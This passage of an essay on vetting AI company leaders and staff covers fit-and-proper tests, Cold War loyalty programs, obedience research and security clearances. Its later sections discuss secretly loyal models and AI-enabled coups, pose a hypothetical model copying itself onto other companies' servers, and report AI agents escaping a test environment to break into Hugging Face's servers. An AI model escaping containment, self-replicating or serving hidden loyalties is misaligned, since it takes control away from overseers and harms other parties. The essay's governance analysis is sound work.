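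These are reasonable controls on models, and the outside auditor and the board committee could be valuable. But all four layers concern whether the models and controls work, not whether the people in charge are fit to lead. A chief executive with a serious conflict of interest could comply with every layer. The fourth also depends on whether the board can stand up to the chief executive, which is doubtful at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

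Some signatories might have trouble with even the simplest part of a bank's test, the limit on how many posts a director can hold. A director of a large euro-area bank could not normally hold two executive posts in unrelated companies. Musk signed for xAI while also running Tesla.

### Jensen Huang and Nvidia

Huang co-founded Nvidia and had led it for 33 years when he signed the accord. The companies that train the leading models depend heavily on Nvidia's chips, though he doesn't control AI in quite the same sense as their heads do. No regulator had to approve him, and until November 2026 Nvidia's board had never had a chair.

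In late October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence agencies had found a close relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, who is not related to him. She is a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that buys Nvidia's chips. The agencies had concluded that she was passing information to Beijing, according to MPR News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). On November 8 Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation and said it had confidence in Jensen Huang.

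Regulators in several industries assess the character of the people in charge as well as their competence. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority considers the honesty, integrity, reputation, competence and financial soundness of candidates for senior roles at banks. Nevada requires applicants for gaming licenses to prove that they are qualified, including that they are of good character, honesty and integrity. In the United States, the Communications Act lets the Federal Communications Commission consider the character of applicants for broadcast licenses, along with their financial and technical qualifications.

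Much of the story remains unproven. As of early December, the main claims stood like this:

| | Admitted | Suspected or reported | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | Huang admits affairs and, separately, a relationship with Alice Huang | One affair was with an executive who reported to him | |
| Spying | | US officials suspect that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | China denies trying to ensnare him; he says he did not believe she was a spy |
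| Secrets | | The FBI is investigating his ties to her | He does not believe he gave her sensitive information |
| Chips | | Megaspeed may have helped restricted chips reach China | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing; Huang says it diverted none, to the best of his knowledge |

Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, a staff email the company published on November 8, contained an admission of infidelity but named nobody. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) nevertheless describes it as admitting an affair with the suspected spy. Huang first acknowledged a relationship with her in a written statement to Congress on December 1, which did not explicitly call it an affair, according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Associated Press could not confirm the report about the Nvidia executive.

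A test at the start of his career would have found none of this. A continuing duty to disclose conflicts of interest might have, because a bank director has to declare things like a close relationship with an executive at a customer. Someone also needs to warn the person if a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them. Huang told Congress that the government never gave him such a warning, known as a defensive briefing. A regulator could have passed one on, though intelligence agencies might not have wanted to reveal what they knew.

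The way the board reinstated him is more troubling than the way he left. It judged his fitness itself in eleven days, while its investigation was still under way. It said it was satisfied with his candor, and it based its confidence that he posed no security risk on input from senior levels of the US government. Trump said he had "convinced" the board (Nolan, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, 2026) and that it had done "what we wanted them to do" (PBS News, *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress*, 2026). The government's assurance is worth much less if the administration wanted him reinstated.

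The board was also under great financial pressure. Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply while Huang was gone and rose about 34% by midday on the day he returned. One analyst told Nolan that the board "had no choice". At Crown, the state protected the casino and replaced the people running it, but Nvidia's board could not easily do the same because investors thought the company's value depended on Huang.

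A British bank in the same position would have had to ask the regulators to approve its chief executive again. The regulators could have waited for the investigation, or approved him on condition that he stayed out of decisions about China. They might still have let him return, and that might have been right, since nobody has shown that he gave away any secrets. But the regulators would have made that decision without having just seen their own shares lose value.

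Congress examined Jensen Huang only afterwards. The Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused him of "willful blindness" after a closed-door interview (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*, 2026). At a Senate hearing two days later, Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to justify selling chips to China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Lawmakers can't suspend a chief executive, though they can embarrass one and change the law.

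Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to a committee of independent directors as well as to the chief executive, and the company is looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to another board committee. These changes are useful because they let staff raise concerns without going through the chief executive. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, recommends this because an executive may already be too attached to listen by the time someone raises concerns. Ma reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, OpenAI 22 and Nvidia 16. These hires will be much less useful if they can only report their concerns to the person they are worried about.

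### A test for AI leaders

A fit-and-proper test for AI could cover only the chief executive, the chair, the head of security and anyone with enough votes to choose the board. Like casino applicants in Nevada, they would have to show where their money came from and who had a claim on them. It would be sensible to move the burden of proof to the regulator for permanent removal, as the FCC does for revocation, but to allow a short suspension on weaker evidence. The regulator should be able to suspend someone's authority over the models without shutting down the company. Each company would also need a deputy whom the regulator had already approved, so that the board could not object to a removal on the grounds that nobody else could do the job.

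Such a test would do little about value drift if it were only an interview at appointment and a form every few years. Crown passed reviews like that. A regulator would have a better chance of noticing drift if it could read old emails and board papers and compare what a chief executive promised with what they later did.

The hardest problem is finding someone to run the test. In 2026 Trump was calling Huang a "great patriot and national treasure", while Amodei was, in Basu's phrase, a "MAGA bogeyman". A test under the president's control might have approved the executive who was under investigation and rejected the one who wanted to slow AI down. It would also have given the president a veto over who runs every leading AI company, even though the president needs no certification to order a nuclear strike. The regulator would need members from more than one party, serving fixed terms. It would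 also have to give written reasons for every refusal, and candidates would need a right to appeal to the courts. It should judge conduct, candor and conflicts of interest, and have no power to ask about a candidate's politics.

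## Loyalty: how vetting has been turned against the innocent

Governments have often judged people's politics in the name of loyalty. Loyalty means keeping a commitment even when that requires sacrifice, and a person can owe it to a constitution, an institution or another person. American federal employees swear to support and defend the Constitution. From August 1934, German soldiers and civil servants swore loyalty to Adolf Hitler by name.

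These loyalties can conflict. Nine FBI employees who were fired after working on the investigation into classified documents at Donald Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate are suing to get their jobs back, according to the Associated Press's *FBI agents and analysts fired for roles in Trump classified files probe* (2026). They say the bureau assigned them to the case and that the administration demanded "political and personal loyalty to Trump". The FBI's director, Kash Patel, says the people he fired had "weaponized" the bureau.

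It can also be hard to tell whom a person is loyal to. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Some may have acted out of loyalty to Altman, and others out of loyalty to the company or to protect the value of their shares. If the people who write a loyalty rule don't specify whom employees must be loyal to, whoever applies the rule will decide.

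### The loyalty programs

In March 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on all civilian federal employees and applicants. The FBI searched its files for each name and investigated further if it found something. Loyalty boards then decided whether there were reasonable grounds to believe the person was disloyal. The evidence could include "sympathetic association" with any group the attorney general had listed as subversive.

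By the time the program ended in 1953, the government had checked nearly 4.8 million people and sent about 26,000 cases to the boards. The boards dismissed or refused to hire about 560 people, or roughly 1 in 8,500 of those checked. Several thousand more resigned or withdrew their applications before a decision. Seth Richardson, who chaired the board that heard appeals, told senators in 1950 that the investigations had not uncovered a single case of espionage.

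Soviet spies had worked in the government, but the FBI found them mostly through defectors and decoded Soviet messages. The messages led it to Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst, in 1949. The loyalty boards examined people's opinions and acquaintances, which a careful spy could easily hide.

Dorothy Bailey, who trained staff for the federal employment service, lost her job because unnamed informants said she was a Communist. She denied it under oath. The informants' claims were unsworn, and Richardson admitted he didn't know who the informants were. At one hearing, officials treated opposition to segregation as possible evidence of disloyalty, asking her whether she had written to the Red Cross about its practice of separating blood by the donor's race.

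The standard also became stricter:

| Year | When the government could remove someone |
|---|---|
| 1947 | There were reasonable grounds to believe the person was disloyal |
| 1951 | There was a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty |
| 1953 | Employing the person was not "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security" |

A person could pass the first test and fail the next without having changed. The diplomat John Service had reported from wartime China that the Communists were strong and likely to gain power. The State Department's board cleared him several times, but in December 1951 Richardson's former board found reasonable doubt about his loyalty, and the department dismissed him the same day. The Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the department had broken its own regulations.

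The 1953 standard came from President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450, which covered drinking, drug addiction and "sexual perversion" as well as loyalty. In January 1954 Eisenhower told Congress that more than 2,200 employees had left under the new program. He didn't say how many were suspected of disloyalty, and the total included people who had resigned without knowing there was anything against them. The count made the program look successful whether or not it had removed anyone dangerous.

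### The Lavender Scare

Officials used the same system to remove gay men and lesbians. The historian David K. Johnson describes the campaign in *The Lavender Scare* (2004). In February 1950 a State Department official told senators that the department had forced out 91 homosexuals. By common estimates, at least about 5,000 people lost federal jobs for the same reason over the next two decades.

Officials argued that foreign agents could blackmail gay employees by threatening to expose them. A Senate committee under Clyde Hoey of North Carolina examined the question in 1950. It counted 4,954 cases of suspected homosexuality in the government since 1947, of which 4,380 were in the armed forces. It could not identify one among these cases in which a foreign power had blackmailed an American into giving up secrets.

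Its main example was Alfred Redl, an Austrian intelligence officer who sold secrets to Russia before the First World War. The head of the CIA told the committee that Russian agents had trapped Redl by exploiting his homosexuality. Historians have since doubted this story, partly because Redl was paid lavishly. Even if it were true, the case of one foreign officer who died in 1913 would be very weak evidence about thousands of American clerks.

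Soviet agents photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, with other men in the mid-1950s and blackmailed him into spying until his arrest in 1962. The threat worked because Vassall could have lost his job and gone to prison if he were exposed. When Soviet agents tried the same trap on the American columnist Joseph Alsop in 1957, he told American officials and refused to cooperate. Alsop risked his reputation, but he didn't work for the government, so it couldn't fire him.

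The ban therefore helped create the blackmail risk that was supposed to justify it, because an employee whose employer already knows and doesn't mind has much less to fear from a blackmailer. It also punished people who removed that risk by telling their employer. In 1982 the CIA dismissed a technician who had told its security office that he was gay. The psychologist Theodore Sarbin reported in 1991 that six of 117 known American spies were gay and that none of the six had spied because of blackmail.

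The Civil Service Commission dropped its general ban on employing gay people in 1975, and in 1995 President Clinton barred agencies from refusing clearances because of sexual orientation. AI companies could make the same mistake with other secrets. If a company dismissed anyone who had used drugs or had an affair, a foreign agent could blackmail engineers who had done either by threatening to tell the company.

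### Oppenheimer

J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1949 he chaired a committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission not to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. Truman decided to go ahead anyway. In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, and a three-person board held a hearing the following spring.

Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's left-wing friends and relatives, whom the commission had known about when it cleared him in 1947. He had also lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, which would worry any investigator. But another charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged others from working on it.

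The Atomic Energy Commission's security board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts about his future work. In June 1954 the commission also voted against restoring his clearance, four to one. It cited his associations and "defects" in his character, and said it did not object to his advice. His consulting contract was due to expire the next day, so the commission could have stopped using his advice without a hearing.

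The hearing was badly unfair. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's phone and passed on what he discussed with his lawyers. The board had read a thick investigative file that his lawyers could not see. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

The case is harder to judge because the adviser did lie in 1943. A vetter who wants to remove an adviser will often find something true to use. Officials had known about this lie for years, so the useful question is why it became disqualifying only after the adviser had lost a policy dispute.

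### What the courts will review

Oppenheimer did not sue, and today he would probably find it hard to win on the merits. *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned a laborer who lost his job at a submarine base because the Navy refused him a clearance over his criminal record. The Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of that refusal. It reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the decision is a prediction about a person's behavior, which outsiders are poorly placed to judge.

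Since *Egan*, lower courts have had to decide what judges may still review. *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) sets out the distinction that the federal appeals court in Washington uses. The appeals court held in *Lee v. Garland* (2024) that judges may not review whether a particular person can be trusted with secrets, even if the person says the decision violated the Constitution. But judges may review the methods an agency used, such as whether its questions violated the right against self-incrimination or whether a colleague knowingly gave the investigators false information.

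This distinction protects some people much better than others. If an agency revokes a critic's clearance without any review, a court can examine that method. If the agency instead investigates the critic, finds an old debt and writes a careful report, a court may have to accept the result, even if the agency would have ignored the same debt in a supporter. Suppose one in five cleared people has something in their past that could justify a revocation. An official who investigated ten critics would have about an 89% chance of finding grounds to revoke at least one clearance.

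### The revocations of 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 former officials. Most had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia might be behind the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop. The administration then revoked the clearances of other critics and opponents. Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026) describes several later rounds, including one in August 2025 against 37 current and former national security officials.

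| Target | Government's stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Four law firms, March–April 2025 | Dishonest or harmful activity, including past work against Trump | Courts blocked all four orders; the government appealed |
| Mark Zaid, a lawyer, March 2025 | His access was "no longer in the national interest" | A court blocked the order and he regained access in January 2026; the government appealed |
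| Chris Krebs, April 2025 | He had abused his office and denied that the 2020 election was rigged | He resigned from his company a week later |
| Frank Kendall, August 2026 | He had disclosed secrets about Air Force One | He denied it and said he would sue |

Krebs had run the federal cybersecurity agency in Trump's first term and had said, correctly, that the 2020 election was secure. The order against him also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where he worked, although his colleagues had nothing to do with the election. Krebs left the company to fight the order.

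The orders against law firms went further, suspending lawyers' clearances, restricting their access to federal buildings and officials, and requiring government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms (Washington Examiner, *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*). Jenner & Block became a target because it had employed a prosecutor who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election, according to Axios' *Trump order hitting ex-Mueller prosecutor's firm is unconstitutional* (2025). The judge in the case of another firm, Perkins Coie, wrote that the order told lawyers to "stick to the party line, or else" (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump executive order targeting law firm Perkins Coie is unconstitutional*).

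Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey all sued over Trump's orders against them and won. Trump withdrew his order against another firm, Paul Weiss, after it promised $40 million of free legal work for causes he supported. Eight other firms made deals without waiting for an order. An official who can threaten to revoke a clearance may get obedience without revoking it.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026) reports that, at the appeal hearing in May 2026, the firms' lawyer said the president had bypassed the 13-step analysis the government normally uses. Texas Lawbook reports that one Perkins Coie lawyer had received a clearance after an individual review on February 12, 2025. The order against the firm came 22 days later.

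Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* reports that the government's lawyer argued courts cannot review a clearance revocation whatever the motive, even if the president revoked the clearance because of the holder's race or religion, or because the holder refused to pay a $1 million bribe. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* thought the clearance provisions were among the government's best chances of a partial win. According to that report, a ruling was expected within weeks of the hearing. The injunctions remain in force unless a higher court lifts them.

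The motive is clearest in Zaid's case. He had represented the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, and Trump had called Zaid a "sleazeball". In February 2025 Zaid sued on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the attack on the Capitol. Four days later, a news outlet reported that Trump planned to revoke Zaid's clearance. The government admitted that no agency had reviewed Zaid individually, and the judge found that his work for such clients was the only reason for the revocation.

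Mark Zaid had held a clearance for more than 20 years and needed it for his work. After the government revoked it, he couldn't read a complaint that he had helped a client file. The judge ordered the government to restore his access while the case continued. The government complied but left open the possibility of revoking his clearance again for new reasons (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*).

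Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, may have a harder case because the Pentagon accused him of specific misconduct. After he criticized the hurried conversion of a jet that Qatar gave Trump, it accused him of disclosing secrets, which would be a good reason to revoke a clearance. But the Pentagon announced its decision on social media and had not told him which secrets he was supposed to have disclosed, his lawyer said in Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026). Without those details, he can only deny the accusation in general terms.

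### Safeguards and secrecy

The most useful safeguard is a written list of disqualifying conduct that other people can check, such as "copied a restricted file without approval", rather than labels such as "disloyal" or "not in the national interest". The current guidelines for American clearances are fairly specific, but they still end in a judgment about the whole person, so a list alone isn't enough.

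The vetter should also have to give reasons, and someone independent should hear appeals. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, lost his clearance in 1953 partly because of statements from people he never got to question. He ended up working as a draftsman for about a quarter of his old salary. In 1959 the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the president had authorized a procedure that denied him the chance to question those people. Eisenhower responded the next year with an order that gave contractors' employees written reasons, a hearing and, in most cases, a chance to question witnesses.

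Courts have enforced procedures like these more readily than they have questioned a vetter's judgment. In July 2026 a divided appeals court upheld an order requiring the CIA and the intelligence director's office to allow appeals by officers they had fired over assignments related to diversity and accessibility (Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*). The government has asked the full court to review the decision (Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*).

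Security officials object that they can't always explain their decisions. If the evidence came from an informant in a foreign intelligence service, a detailed explanation could get the informant killed. That is a serious reason not to show the accused everything, but it doesn't justify hiding the evidence from everyone. An appeal panel with clearances could read the file and question the informant's handler, and the accused could get a summary. In Bailey's case, even the people deciding the appeal didn't know who had accused her.

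The need for secrecy doesn't justify vague criteria either, and often there is no secret to protect. The government didn't claim to have hidden evidence against Zaid. The 1995 clearance order already lets agency heads withhold parts of the appeal process to protect national security, but only if they personally certify that this is necessary. A similar rule would suit an AI company, provided an outside panel could see each certificate and the evidence behind it.

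None of this would reliably stop someone from using an ordinary debt as an excuse to remove a critic. The outside auditors who look for bias in monitoring could also check whether critics are suspended more often than other staff with similar debts. In an individual case, the panel could ask when the company learned of the debt and why it didn't act then.

### How vetting can control an AI project

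Whoever decides who may work on a model can influence what happens to it. Suppose a company's nine-member safety committee votes five to four against releasing a model. If the head of security then suspends the access of two members who voted against release, the committee can vote again and approve it by four to three without anyone having changed their mind about whether the model is safe.

Vetting can also change an organization's values slowly. Suppose half of a team of 100 engineers would refuse to help the chief executive get around the board, and each year the company replaces ten of them with people who wouldn't refuse. After three years, only 20 of the 100 would refuse, although none of the engineers has changed their mind. Checking individuals for value drift would miss this. Even fewer than 20 might actually object, because those who remained would have seen what happened to the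 others.

Most staff at AI companies don't need a government clearance for their ordinary work. If the government took over a leading project or required clearances to work on its models, then on the Justice Department's reading of *Egan*, the president could exclude any of the staff for any reason and no court could intervene. Courts may also defer to security claims about a company. In September 2026 a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

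Leaving vetting to the company's chief executive would create the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone still needs the power to suspend people quickly, because a person stealing model weights could finish before a panel meets. A company could let its security team suspend an employee's access for a few days, with the employee on full pay, and require an outside panel to approve anything longer. A suspended committee member should keep their vote, or the committee should put off the decision until the panel has ruled, so that the suspension doesn't change the result.

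## Obedience or conscience: what a reliable person should do

A leader who removes critics ends up with staff who are unlikely to refuse an order. Vetting can unintentionally produce the same result, because employers like people who do as they are told. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, described the underlying problem in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a book about control of nuclear weapons. The weapons must always fire when there is a valid order and never fire otherwise. Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma, because measures that help with one requirement often make the other harder to meet.

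Selecting people who will always carry out orders can remove the ones who would refuse an illegal order. Suppose a tenth of the candidates for launch duty would refuse an order they believed was illegal, and four-fifths of those admit it when interviewed. If the interviewers reject everyone who admits it, about 2% of the people they hire would refuse.

### Hering, Petrov and Arkhipov

Harold Hering was an Air Force major who had served on air rescue crews in Vietnam. In 1973, while training as a missile officer, he asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course, and in 1975 it discharged him for failing to show "acceptable qualities of leadership". At his hearing, it argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether the order was lawful. Hering replied that he needed to know because he was a human being.

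Whether Hering was unwilling to do the job is still debatable. By his own account, he would have launched on a lawful order and only wanted to know what safeguards existed. The Air Force could reasonably worry that an officer who needed an answer would hesitate when there were only minutes to act, though an officer who had the same doubts and kept quiet would have passed the course. Hering's question was also a good one, because launch codes can show that an order came from the president, but not that the president is sane or is obeying the law.

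Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning center on September 26, 1983, when its satellite system showed five incoming American missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, reasoning that a real attack would involve far more than five. He later said he had put the odds that the warning was real at about even, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

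Petrov had no missiles to fire, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, though he is often called the man who saved the world. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because several systems had to confirm an attack.

The story of Vasily Arkhipov is even less certain. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. He then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Popular versions are more specific, saying that three officers had to agree to fire and Arkhipov alone voted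 no. Another submarine captain from the same mission doubted that anyone had come close to firing.

Neither Petrov nor Arkhipov clearly disobeyed an order. Petrov's job included judging whether the data made sense, and Arkhipov, as the brigade's chief of staff, had the standing to advise a captain. Their stories are better evidence for giving people room to use their judgment than for hiring people inclined to disobey.

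Being right also doesn't prove that the two men had good judgment. If a warning system gives one false alarm a year and the yearly chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000, an officer who dismisses every alarm without looking will be right about 99.9% of the time. That officer's record would look much like Petrov's until a real attack came.

### What Milgram found

From 1961 to 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested how far ordinary people would go when an authority told them to hurt someone. An experimenter instructed each participant to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram varied who else was in the room:

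| Situation | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Participant gives the shocks without any peers present | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Two peers, also actors, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| A peer gives the shocks and the participant only helps | 37 of 40 (93%) |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 0 of 20 |

Participants were far more likely to refuse when others refused with them, but one other refuser may not be enough. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, stopping it early for ethical reasons, 70% of participants were ready to continue past 150 volts. Among those who had watched one other person refuse, the share was still 63%.

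Most staff at an AI company are in the position of the participants who only helped. They keep the computers running or prepare the data while someone else gives the order, and they can easily feel that the result is someone else's responsibility.

The experiment also resembles value drift, because the shocks rose by only 15 volts at a time. Someone who had just given 300 volts had little reason to refuse to give 315. In a 2008 reanalysis, Dominic Packer found that people who stopped were most likely to do so at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out. This suggests that a clear line helps people notice how far they have gone.

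Milgram's figures don't measure how staff would behave at work. Some participants suspected that the shocks were fake, and later analysis of Milgram's records suggests that those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to disobey. But the experiments do suggest it is unwise to ask candidates whether they would refuse. When Milgram described the procedure to 110 people and asked how far they would go, all of them predicted that they would stop before the end.

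### Whom should a company choose?

Two orders at an imaginary AI company show why it is hard to say whether a reliable person should obey or follow their conscience. In one, the chief executive lawfully orders the release of a new model, which later helps terrorists make a biological weapon. In the other, a model is copying itself onto other companies' computers, and the chief executive orders an engineer to shut it down. The engineer is mistakenly sure that this is a false alarm and refuses.

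One answer is to hire obedient people and rely on their leaders' judgment. The best argument for this is that voters can remove a president but not a missile officer, so an officer who overrules the president takes a decision away from the public. Feaver has written that civilian leaders have "a right to be wrong". Leaders also tend to know more than any one subordinate, and an enemy is less likely to attack a country whose forces will certainly respond.

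Obedient staff would shut down the runaway model at once, but they would also release the dangerous one if ordered to, and the only protection would be the chief executive's judgment. That relies heavily on the person whom vetting usually checks least. Obedience also spreads value drift, because if the leader's aims slowly change, the conduct of everyone who obeys will change with them. The democratic argument for obedience is much weaker in a company, since the public did not elect the chief executive.

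Another answer is to look for people willing to refuse. Refusal can work when every check higher up has failed. Ghiotto (2025) argues that the American military should be the final check on a president who orders a coup or the murder of a rival. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity might protect that president from prosecution, but it does not make the orders lawful.

Independent-minded staff might block a dangerous release if they recognised the danger and the chief executive couldn't find someone else to carry it out. But an independent-minded engineer might also refuse to shut down a runaway model. An employer can't select only the people whose refusals will turn out to be right.

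A company could instead choose people who are loyal to law and procedure rather than to any person. American military law is close to this. Service members can be prosecuted for disobeying orders, but they must obey only lawful ones, and "just following orders" is no defense for a crime, according to a sourcebook from The Orders Project. The NLG Military Law Task Force's *Position paper in defense of Senator Mark Kelly and others*, from an advocacy group, quotes an old Supreme Court opinion that sets the test at what "a person of ordinary intelligence would know" to be illegal.

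This approach is attractive because staff don't have to decide whether an order is wise, only whether it breaks a rule that everyone could read beforehand. With a written shutdown procedure, the doubtful engineer would have no excuse for refusing. But law-abiding staff would also carry out the disastrous release, because it was lawful.

A company can write its procedures so that even staff who would never rebel can refuse some dangerous orders. For example, if a named safety team must approve every model before release, an order to skip the approval is itself a breach. This helps only with dangers that somebody foresaw, and it fails if the chief executive can rewrite the procedure just before a release.

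Rules can also be unclear when they matter most. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) describes the legal confusion when a senior commander defies an apparently lawful order to use force in ways that threaten people's liberties at home. American courts-martial presume that orders are lawful, so a soldier who refuses one risks being wrong. If generals with legal advisers struggle to judge such orders, an engineer on a night shift probably would too.

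It still seems best to choose most staff for their loyalty to procedure and give them a limited right to refuse. How far that right extends should depend on the harm a mistaken refusal could do. An engineer who wrongly refuses to release a model causes a delay, while one who wrongly refuses to shut a model down may cause irreversible harm. The company could therefore let staff decline to take part in a release without penalty, but give nobody the right to obstruct an emergency shutdown. Nuclear forces have less freedom to allow refusals because deterrence depends on a quick response. An AI company can usually accept a delay, though one in a close race with a rival may not feel that it can.

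### When AI replaces the people who could refuse

Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to carry out a coup and officials to keep the government running afterwards, and either group can ruin the plan by refusing to take part. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the soldiers' and officials' work. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, discusses the argument at length in the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025).

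Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey the leader personally. A few people at an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to them, and those models could pass that loyalty on to the successors they help build. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons too quickly for anyone else to respond.

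A plot that needs fewer people is much less likely to be stopped by a refusal. Suppose a plot fails if anyone it needs refuses, and each person has a 10% chance of refusing. If it needs 50 people, the chance that they all go along is about 0.5%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only three people, the chance is 73%. To make the small plot as unlikely to succeed as the large one, each of the three would have to be about 83% likely to refuse.

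Real people are not so independent. Milgram's participants copied those around them, so refusals could spread through a large group or never start. Plotters also choose helpers who are likely to agree, and a single refusal seldom stops a coup. Still, a plot with three willing members has far fewer opportunities to go wrong than a large one.

Skeptics can reply that a coup needs more than labor. A new ruler still has to persuade the public, the courts and foreign governments, and people who control power stations or ports could refuse to cooperate. These obstacles would make a seizure of power harder in the near future, but they are less reassuring if AI systems eventually run the power stations and ports too.

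If only a few people are left who could refuse, choosing them well matters more than when there were thousands. But no screening method comes close to identifying people who are 83% likely to defy a chief executive. Davidson and his co-authors put more weight on rules and technical checks. They want developers to build models that refuse to help with a coup, auditors to look for secret loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the strongest systems.

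A model that can refuse raises the always/never problem again. Thousands of copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistake, whereas a mistaken officer can stop only one crew. Whoever can retrain the model can also train it not to refuse, which is harder to do with an officer. A refusal built into a model is therefore worth little if the people it might hinder can change it alone.

### The OpenAI dismissals

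Even at a company that wants its staff to use their judgment, managers and staff may disagree about what good judgment is. Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

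In July, OpenAI had disclosed a serious accident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He responded that "talking to METR was my job", according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email.

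Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the executive had given Wang access to the email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with people at other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three also deny leaking information about a new model's design to the press.

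OpenAI reportedly fired three safety researchers after checking their personal phones. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the company found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

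Using disappearing messages is weak evidence that someone is a leaker. A leaker would probably use them, but so do many people who just like privacy. If nine in ten leakers and half of innocent researchers used them, finding that someone did would less than double the odds that they were a leaker.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting details of how its models work, because they can help a rival or a foreign government even if the person who passes them on means well. The company had also just found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside, but they also say that sharing edited materials with outsiders was part of Balesni's job. The two sides may agree about much of what happened but disagree about who was entitled to decide which details were sensitive.

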